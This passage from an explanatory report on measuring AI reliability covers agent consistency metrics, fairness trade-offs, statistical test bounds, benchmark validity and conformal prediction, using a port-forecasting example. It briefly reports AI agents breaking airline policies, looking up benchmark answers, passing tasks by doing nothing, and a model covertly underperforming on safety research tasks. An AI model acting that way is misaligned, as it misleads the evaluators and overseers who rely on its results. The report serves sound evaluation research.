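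Using few runs also inflates an agent's score. With only five runs per task, B's expected score is about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because five runs sometimes agree by luck. The researchers chose a formula that describes the runs they observed rather than one that estimates the long-run rate. Their first formula was worse because it gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. They corrected it after four readers independently pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard.

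Agents can also reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare how often each type of action occurs in different runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two frequency distributions. They compare the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. An agent that searches, reads and answers in one run, and reads, searches and answers in another, scores 1 for its types of action but 0.33 for their order. For the remaining measure, which covers resources such as time and money, they divide each resource's standard deviation by its mean, average these ratios and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

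Rabanser and colleagues accept that not every user needs an agent to take the same steps each time, and they advise users to leave the measures of action out of the total where flexibility is worth more. A bank may want the same steps because it must explain every transaction to an auditor, while a researcher may want the agent to find a way around a dead link.

### Two fairness measures that can conflict

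A shipping line might call the port's forecasts fair if they are calibrated within groups, meaning that ships given a 60% chance of delay are late 60% of the time, whichever line they belong to. It might instead call them fair if error rates are equal, meaning that punctual ships of every line are equally likely to be wrongly flagged as late, and late ships of every line are equally likely to be correctly flagged. An imperfect model generally cannot meet both definitions when one line's ships are late more often than another's.

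Suppose ships from large shipping lines are late 20% of the time and ships from small lines 40%. The model gives every ship either a 60% or a 10% chance of delay, and these scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups. The planner treats 60% as a warning.

| Per 100 ships | Large lines | Small lines |
|---|---|---|
| Given 60% | 20, of which 12 late | 60, of which 36 late |
| Given 10% | 80, of which 8 late | 40, of which 4 late |
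| Punctual ships wrongly flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Late ships missed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

A punctual ship from a small line is four times as likely to get a false warning as one from a large line, even though every score is calibrated.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that better modelling cannot remove the conflict unless it removes all error. The proof uses average scores instead of error rates. Let p be the share of a group's ships that are late, x the average score of its punctual ships and y the average score of its late ones. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of late ships in the group, so

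(1 − p)x + py = p.

Equal treatment requires x and y to be the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, the only common solution to the two equations is x = 0 and y = 1. The model would have to give every punctual ship 0% and every late ship 100%. Without perfect prediction, the requirements are compatible only if the groups are late equally often. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) reports the corresponding result for false positives and false negatives.

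The port therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. The planner needs calibrated scores to allocate berths efficiently, while a punctual small line cares about false alarms because it may lose its place in the queue after a warning. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrong on the face of it, so on that definition a difference between two rates is not enough to show whether anyone has been wronged. Neither measure would detect a fault in the records. If small ships arrive late because the port keeps telling them to slow down, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still reflect the port's favouritism.

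### Harm as frequency times severity

Accuracy counts every error once, although some errors are far worse than others. The usual correction multiplies how often something goes wrong by how bad it is:

expected harm = P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

A violation here means breaking a stated rule, whether or not it causes harm. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that skips an identity check because the caller already knows the booking number. The caller is genuine and no one is harmed, but a thief who guessed a booking number could exploit the same shortcut. To calculate a safety score, the researchers weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and subtract the product from 1.

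The product can be the same for many small harms as for a few large ones. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. Pan and colleagues use the same product and warn that agents' failures tend to have a heavy tail, with most harmless and a few catastrophic. A fixed severity scale makes this worse. At the port, a grounding costs 4,000 times as much as a wrong forecast at an ordinary berth, but on this scale the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. The port could measure harm in euros instead, but its estimate would then depend almost entirely on the chance of a grounding, and a test on 400 past ships would probably not include one.

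### Properties judged from documents and user studies

Some important properties have no comparable formula. The TAID Working Group's catalogue lists "None" under "metrics" for about a third of its properties, including autonomy, usability and predictability, although others measure predictability with the Brier score. A few engineering properties do have exact formulas. Availability, for example, is the average time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the average time to recovery. A scheduling program that runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore is therefore available 99% of the time.

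For transparency, the TAID Working Group suggests looking at documentation, explanations of outputs, disclosure of data sources and analysis of bias. For traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct what a system did and why, it lists risk assessments, audits and logs. For governability, which includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, it lists response times, incident counts and surveys of stakeholders. For accountability, it only refers readers to other research.

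These are often the right kinds of evidence, but they establish less than they may appear to. Having documents on file doesn't show that a planner could find an answer in them when she needs it. An experiment could test that by giving planners the documents and a set of questions. The catalogue proposes a similar test for explainability, which measures how much a piece of information helps to answer standard questions about the system. A survey that finds users satisfied measures their trust in the system rather than its trustworthiness.

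Organisations also rely on human ratings when no metric exists. The construction company STRABAG used an AI system to identify transport projects likely to lose money. According to *Towards a Conceptual Modeling of Trustworthiness in AI-Based Big Data Analysis* (2025), introducing the system took much longer than expected because users had to develop suitable trust in it, and human evaluation took the place of a formal measure of trustworthiness. The paper proposes scoring validity, capability and reproducibility from 0 to 1 and treating the three scores as a point in a cube, but leaves the rules for calculating the scores to future work.

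### A reliability study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, applied 12 of these metrics to agents built on 15 language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They use the term "reliability" rather than "trustworthiness" because trustworthiness also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, which they did not measure.

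| Group | Metrics | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; resources | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed environment; reworded instructions | Accuracy with each alteration, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without violations; severity of violations | Another language model, GPT-4o, examines the record of each run |

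The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA's questions are fairly easy for people but take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The researchers used 165 of them. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent acts for an airline and handles a simulated customer's request, such as a refund or a different flight. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

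For the robustness tests, the researchers used GPT-4o to write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 20%. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

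Newer models were much more accurate, but the overall reliability score rose only a little over the 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of permitted actions in τ-bench's airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

Consistency improved least. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run, even at temperature zero. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Consistency also varies by task. Princeton University's *Agent*, the dashboard's page on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gives the model a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

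The agents coped well with faults and altered data formats, and most scored close to 1. But the fault test may have been mild. In the published outline of the code, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with successive chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of all calls would therefore reach the agent as failures (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Scores differed much more between models when the instructions were reworded, particularly on GAIA, where reading a question slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different search.

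Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, though agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. The confidence of such models roughly reflects how often they fail, but not which tasks they fail.

The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so it can hide how poorly an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Benchmark*, the GAIA results page of Princeton University's dashboard, the most accurate agent solves 79.2% of the tasks and has a predictability of 0.80. It would have scored about 0.84 if it had stated 79% confidence every time. Its AUROC is 0.57, barely better than chance. GPT-5.5 also has a predictability of 0.80, but it solves only 62.8% of the tasks and has an AUROC of 0.76. GPT-5.5 would therefore be more useful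 to someone deciding which answers to check.

Recent models broke fewer rules. Averaged over both sets of tasks, the least accurate agent on the dashboard completed 67% of tasks without a violation and the most accurate one 99%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Serious violations were rare, which makes their severity hard to measure. Agents committed so few violations on GAIA that every agent's severity score is exactly 0.50 or 1.00.

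The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a separate hard constraint, so good consistency cannot make up for deleting a customer's records.

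The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy needs careful interpretation because the two scales are not comparable. On the dashboard, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum, so they had little room to improve. Weak agents can also score well on consistency by failing consistently. On GAIA, the least accurate agent solves 12.9% of the tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent. The results for particular dimensions, such as poor discrimination on GAIA, are therefore more informative than the gap between the two trends.

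Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy doesn't make reliability redundant, because two equally accurate but imperfect agents can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but say that real agents are far from perfect.

The researchers acknowledge several limitations. Their two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do. They used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each set, and another could produce a different profile. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement, and the choice and weighting of metrics are partly subjective. Running models at temperature zero may overstate the consistency of agents whose users choose a higher setting to get better answers. The study also left out deliberate attacks. For agents that change things in the world, Pan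 and colleagues would add two dimensions: recoverability, measured for instance by how quickly staff detect and reverse a failure, and governability, or whether people can audit and restrict the agent's decisions.

In late November 2026, the Princeton University dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none released after May. Its newest results had not changed the pattern, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. By then, the researchers had also blocked several ways agents could look up the GAIA answers, including from copies posted online.

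## How far do test results support a claim about real use?

A test score describes how an AI system handled one set of cases, but a port using the system wants to know how it will handle next year's ships. The score can mislead the port if the test has too few cases to reveal a rare failure, if its mix of cases differs from real traffic, or if it measures something other than the property the port cares about. Adding cases solves only the first problem. It makes the score more precise but doesn't correct errors caused by the wrong mix of cases or a faulty answer key.

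### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Suppose a system passes n tests without a failure. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make the record even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

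p ≈ 3/n.

When a system has no failures in testing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. Testing on 400 ships without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.75%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or four years of the port's traffic. If there is a single failure, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

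The rule can also reject good systems, so failing the test does not show that a system is bad. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 585,000.

For systems that run continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and the upper bound on λ after t hours without failure is again about 3/t. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 342 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The requirement is still reasonable, because a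 system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask directly how likely the system is to keep working. If an observer starts with no prior opinion and sees the system run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, but only a 9% chance of surviving the next ten thousand.

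### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as who built it and how. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such knowledge adds and found that it adds little. If a team's last n projects all succeeded and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. A mathematical proof can establish that a design has some property, but not that the design matches the real system and its surroundings.

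Redundancy also adds less than one might hope, because programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and so do AI systems. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million only if their failures were independent. In *Taxi* (2026), four AI agents built on different language models judged 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws. All four were wrong about 574 of the warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. A single code repository accounted for 265 of the 574, but the other repositories showed the same pattern, with 309 shared errors against about 65 expected. A port that used a second language model to check the first would have to measure how often the two err together.

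A simpler safeguard might be more effective, for example a short program that compares each ship's draught with the depth of its proposed berth and blocks any unsafe assignment. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating safety functions in this way so that complex software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time never assumed a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety software.

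Conservative Bayesian inference combines prior evidence with test results. Assessors state only the beliefs about the failure rate that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable probability distribution consistent with those beliefs (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). Ordinary Bayesian inference instead starts with a complete distribution, which few assessors can justify.

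Suppose the port's engineers can defend 90% confidence, before any testing, that the berth-checking program fails at most once in 100,000 uses. They need 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable distribution places the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are approximately

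(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(0.00009n),

where 0.00009 is the difference between the two failure rates. The odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 tests instead of 30,000. If the engineers could defend only 50% confidence at the start, they would need about 32,700 tests. That is more than the rule of three requires, because the method assumes the worst about everything they left unstated. The saving comes entirely from the 90%, so that figure needs good evidence of its own.

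### Why correlated trials count for less

The calculations so far assume that the result of one trial gives no information about the next. But the port's 400 test ships arrived over only 20 days, and errors cluster in storms. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 20 ships a day and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 ships carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. The chance that the model's long-run accuracy is at least 80%, which was more than 99% under independence, falls below 90%. In the extreme case, in which all of a day's forecasts succeed or fail together, even a perfect record on 400 ships would amount to 20 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.75% to about 14%.

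Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence between test results can change a conservative assessment significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which uses the same conservative method, shows that additional successes can even lower an assessor's confidence if prior evidence is weak. This can happen because a long run of successes may mean either that the system rarely fails or that its results are so strongly correlated that one success makes the next almost certain. In the second case, a system slightly worse than required could produce a very long run of successes before a long run of failures. An assessor who can't rule that out gains little from more tests of the same sort, and would do better to test on different days and in different conditions.

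### Matching the cases met in use

To estimate a failure rate in use, testers need cases in the proportions that users will meet. Engineers call a description of those proportions an operational profile. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the usual procedure for safety-critical software: draw test cases at random according to the profile and require that the software pass them all. As with the sepsis model, the result may not hold elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

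When testers know the mix in use, they can correct a test that has a different one by weighting each type of case:

rate in use = Σ (share of cases in use × rate in the test).

If the port's model is right for 89.1% of ships in calm weather and 78% in storms, a test split equally between the two gives an accuracy of 83.6%. If only one ship in ten arrives in a storm, the model's accuracy in real use is about 88% (0.9 × 89.1% + 0.1 × 78%).

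Such weights can greatly change a safety result. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests that a chatbot fails to refuse by how common those requests are in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In WildChat, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. By this formula, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a sexual one about once in 110. The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its other numbers. The estimate also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the test.

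A representative sample of ordinary use contains very few dangerous cases, so testers have to sample those separately. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) does this for air traffic control. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions aloud, and in the test a language model judges whether each repetition, called a readback, is safe. The test has 1,000 readbacks, 100 from each of ten categories, and 700 contain errors of high, critical or extreme risk. A random sample of radio traffic would have to be very large to include 100 examples of a rare error.

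But an enriched test cannot directly show how a system will perform in use. Suppose a model catches 95% of faulty readbacks and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. On this test, with 700 faulty readbacks and 300 correct ones, it would raise 665 correct alarms and 15 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be right. If only 1 in 100 real readbacks were faulty, about 16% of its alarms would be right, and controllers might start to ignore it. The test is good evidence about the two error rates, but the share of correct alarms also depends on how common faulty readbacks are in real traffic.

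Tests can also differ from real use in ways that a list of case types doesn't show. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that a model performed differently on matched tasks depending on how the work was framed.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare models. Even a large, representative benchmark can lack construct validity, meaning it does not measure the property it is said to measure. For example, a test of medical reasoning may mostly measure whether a model remembers textbook answers.

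In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark developers deal with this problem. They used keyword search and a language model to narrow down 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, then had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions covered contested concepts. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most cases readers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

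The choice of tasks was often weak too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Its questions don't test how a model handles harder numbers. The review's percentages depend partly on judgement, since pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

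Evidence of validity can also come from the scores themselves. Two benchmarks should rank models similarly if they measure the same property, which psychologists call convergent validity, and less similarly if they measure different properties, which is called discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They analysed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding four on which the models scored too similarly and four with formatting problems.

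Benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed. Correlations between their rankings were frequently close to zero or negative for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content. Capability benchmarks did not clearly separate different abilities, since tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning agreed with each other about as well as tests of the same ability did. Within a subset of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

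Wrong answers on BBQ, a widely used test of bias, can come from poor reasoning as well as bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a better score may show only that the new model reads more carefully.

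Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because bias may be several distinct properties, and two sound tests could then rank models differently. Desai and colleagues also had to decide how to group the benchmarks, because developers often described their aims vaguely. Still, anyone choosing a model for its "bias score" needs to know which form of bias the test covers.

### Safety scores and their judges

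Safety benchmark questions often have no agreed correct answer, so a language model usually judges whether each response is unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of the questions from that of the judge. They had 13 open models answer the questions from five benchmarks once, then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. The table shows the results for one set of questions, ForbiddenQuestions.

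| Scoring method | What counts against the model | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Complying in breach of a usage policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

The answers were identical in every row. Across the study, changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the questions did, although with 13 models the evidence for this is only suggestive. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but models in the middle could move a long way, and one model tuned for finance moved nine places. A buyer comparing two mid-ranked models could therefore reverse their order by choosing another judge.

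A single score can also combine unrelated behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 81 AI models on 398 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Some items are direct requests, some embed the request in a longer text, and others ask for copyrighted material. A statistical model with a separate ability for each type of item predicted unseen results better than any with one general ability. Two AI models with the same total score could therefore differ greatly in how readily they reproduce a copyrighted book. Three related datasets did not help distinguish AI models, because the average pass rate on each was 92% to 94%.

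Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks with prepared triggers. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude remark the same as a dangerous instruction. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels on principled grounds. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model responded to a single isolated message, although real users can rephrase a refused request or work up to it gradually. They describe their counts as indicative, but the pattern is clear enough that a good score can't be taken as evidence of safety in general.

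### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Faster computers have made it practical to run huge numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the main doubt is then whether the test software and its answer key are right. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors of this kind in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench's airline tasks to measure the reliability of AI agents.

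Such errors distort measured calibration as well as accuracy. An agent that solved all 50 tasks and stated 95% confidence each time would be slightly underconfident, with a true calibration error of 0.05. If the answer key rejected its solutions to all 24 faulty tasks, its measured accuracy would be 52% and its measured calibration error 0.43. It would look very overconfident, while an equally capable agent that stated 52% confidence would look perfectly calibrated. Training the first agent to improve this score would teach it to lower its confidence in correct answers.

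This is an extreme case, because not every fault leads to a wrong mark, but the real results changed in the same direction. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly, and calibration improved most clearly among the reliability measures. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent whose correct answer is marked wrong every time still looks consistent.

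The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, has faults too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made every expected change and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations, so the agent failed the task.

Benchmark errors can also favour the agent. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose correct solution makes no change to the database. (The count of faulty τ-bench tasks is also 24, by coincidence.) On these tasks, the automatic check cannot tell a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. The automated review in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) would miss such undeserved passes because it covers only failed runs. For each failed run, it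 gives a language model the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key, and asks whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Checking a sample of the passes as well would help to catch the undeserved ones.

### What a test claim has to state

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. A change to the model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate the old evidence, so the claim should name the version. It should also give the number of trials and failures, the uncertainty, how testers chose the cases and the source of the correct answers.

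Suppose the port tests a replacement for its forecasting model on ships that need the two deep berths. Two such ships arrive each day, and storms affect one day in ten. A well-supported claim might read:

Over 320 days, 640 ships arrived bound for the deep berths, and Version 3 made no wrong forecasts for any of them. A forecast was wrong if it put a ship on the wrong side of the two-hour limit, according to arrival times that staff had checked against radar. With 95% confidence, the error rate for this mix of traffic is below 0.5% if errors are independent, or below 1% if the forecasts for both ships on a day tend to be wrong together. Only 64 of the ships arrived in storms, so the error rate in storms could be as high as 4.6%.

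The port had required at least 99.5% accuracy at the deep berths overall and 99% in storms. The record meets the overall requirement only if errors on the same day are independent, which the port would have to investigate. It falls well short of the storm requirement. Meeting that would take about 300 storm arrivals without an error, or roughly four years. Until then, if same-day errors prove independent, the port could use the forecasts for deep berths in calm weather. A planner could assign those berths by hand in storms.

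## How can an AI system signal that an answer should not be relied on?

The port can use the weather to decide whether to rely on its forecasts for the deep berths, because anyone can see a storm coming. Most wrong answers come with no such visible sign. A system can help by attaching a warning to doubtful answers or by abstaining, which means declining to answer and leaving the decision to a person or another procedure.

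### Average accuracy and the case in hand

The port's forecasts are right for 88% of ships, but the planner has to decide about one ship. Accuracy for similar ships would be more relevant, but each condition she adds, such as a storm or a small shipping line, leaves fewer past cases from which to estimate it.

De Cauwer's *Building Trust in AI systems with missclassification detectors* gives the example of a model that rates patients' risk of pancreatic cancer and is right 81% of the time. Its low-risk ratings are right 90% of the time, its medium-risk ratings 73% and its high-risk ratings 78%. A doctor can therefore rely more on a low rating than on a medium one. But the 90% figure is the same for every patient rated low, even one whose records are unlike any other patient's.

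The usual method is to compute a score for each case and treat the answer as doubtful if the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. A single answer is either right or wrong, so testers can check the score only over many cases, by seeing whether the errors are concentrated among the doubtful answers.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. If the port's model gives a ship a 30% chance of being late, its answer is "on time" with 70% confidence. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that the system answers, and risk as the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate in the port example. Raising the threshold usually reduces both coverage and risk.

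The port can choose the threshold from its costs. Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces to 1957, assumes a fixed cost for each abstention. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost of an error. The system should answer when this is less than the cost of referring the case to a person, so

threshold = 1 − (cost of referral ÷ cost of an error).

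A wrong forecast at an ordinary berth costs the port €5,000. If referring a ship to the planner, who telephones the captain, costs €500, the threshold is 90%. The table shows the effect of several thresholds on 1,000 invented forecasts with calibrated probabilities.

| Threshold | Ships answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Cost of errors | Cost of referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
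| None | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |
| 80% | 800 | 46 | 5.8% | €230,000 | €100,000 | €330,000 |
| 90% | 650 | 22 | 3.4% | €110,000 | €175,000 | €285,000 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% | €50,000 | €250,000 | €300,000 |

At 90%, the planner phones about seven ships a day. The port makes fewer mistakes at 95%, but it spends more on calls than it saves.

The rule does not require exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Calibration errors matter only when they move a case across the threshold.

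At the deep berths, where a wrong forecast costs €200,000 on average, the threshold rises to 99.75%. The port would need about 1,200 forecasts at that level of confidence, without an error, to show that they are right 99.75% of the time. The calculation also assumes that a telephone call always gives the right answer. If the planner is wrong about one referred ship in 500, each deep-berth referral costs another €400 on average, and the threshold falls to 99.55%.

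Some organisations cannot assign a cost to an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to the cost-based rule. An organisation can limit the error rate and answer as many cases as possible within that limit, or it can fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. If the planner has time for only four calls a day, the port must answer 80% of cases and accept an error rate of 5.8%.

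A port that tries many thresholds and picks the one with the fewest errors may pick one that did well by chance. To guard against this, *Learn then Test* (2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis and keeps it only if held-out cases give enough evidence that its error rate is below the limit. In a demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the limit was 15%, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding it. Even if the port chose its threshold in advance, 10 errors in 500 answers would let it conclude with 90% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3.1%.

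### Conformal prediction

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the confidence figures it uses. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, even if the model is badly calibrated. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

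Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the split version. With a target error rate α, it has four steps:

1. Train the model on some of the data and set aside n other cases for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is higher the worse the true answer fits the model. One such score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
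3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, return every possible answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration ships and a 10% error target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score (0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90). If that score is 0.55, the system returns every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 45%. For a ship with a 20% chance of delay, it returns only "on time". For one with a 48% chance, it returns both "late" and "on time", so the planner knows that the forecast is too uncertain to choose between them.

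The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new ship is like the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds regardless of the model's quality, but a bad model produces larger and less useful sets.

The argument needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. This holds for ships drawn independently from the same traffic, but not for ninety-nine ships from July followed by one from a January gale. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) extends the method to non-exchangeable data, but the guarantee weakens to 1 − α − η, where η is a penalty. The guarantee is therefore useful to a port only if the port can show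 that η is small.

Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the long-run coverage from one set of 99 independent cases varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If many ports each calibrated on 99 ships, about 6% of them would end up with coverage below 85%. (Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the truth, not the share of cases answered.)

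The 90% is also an average over ships. Two of the port's 20 daily ships need a deep berth, so these ships make up a tenth of its traffic. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of the other ships but only 45% of the deep-berth ships, overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

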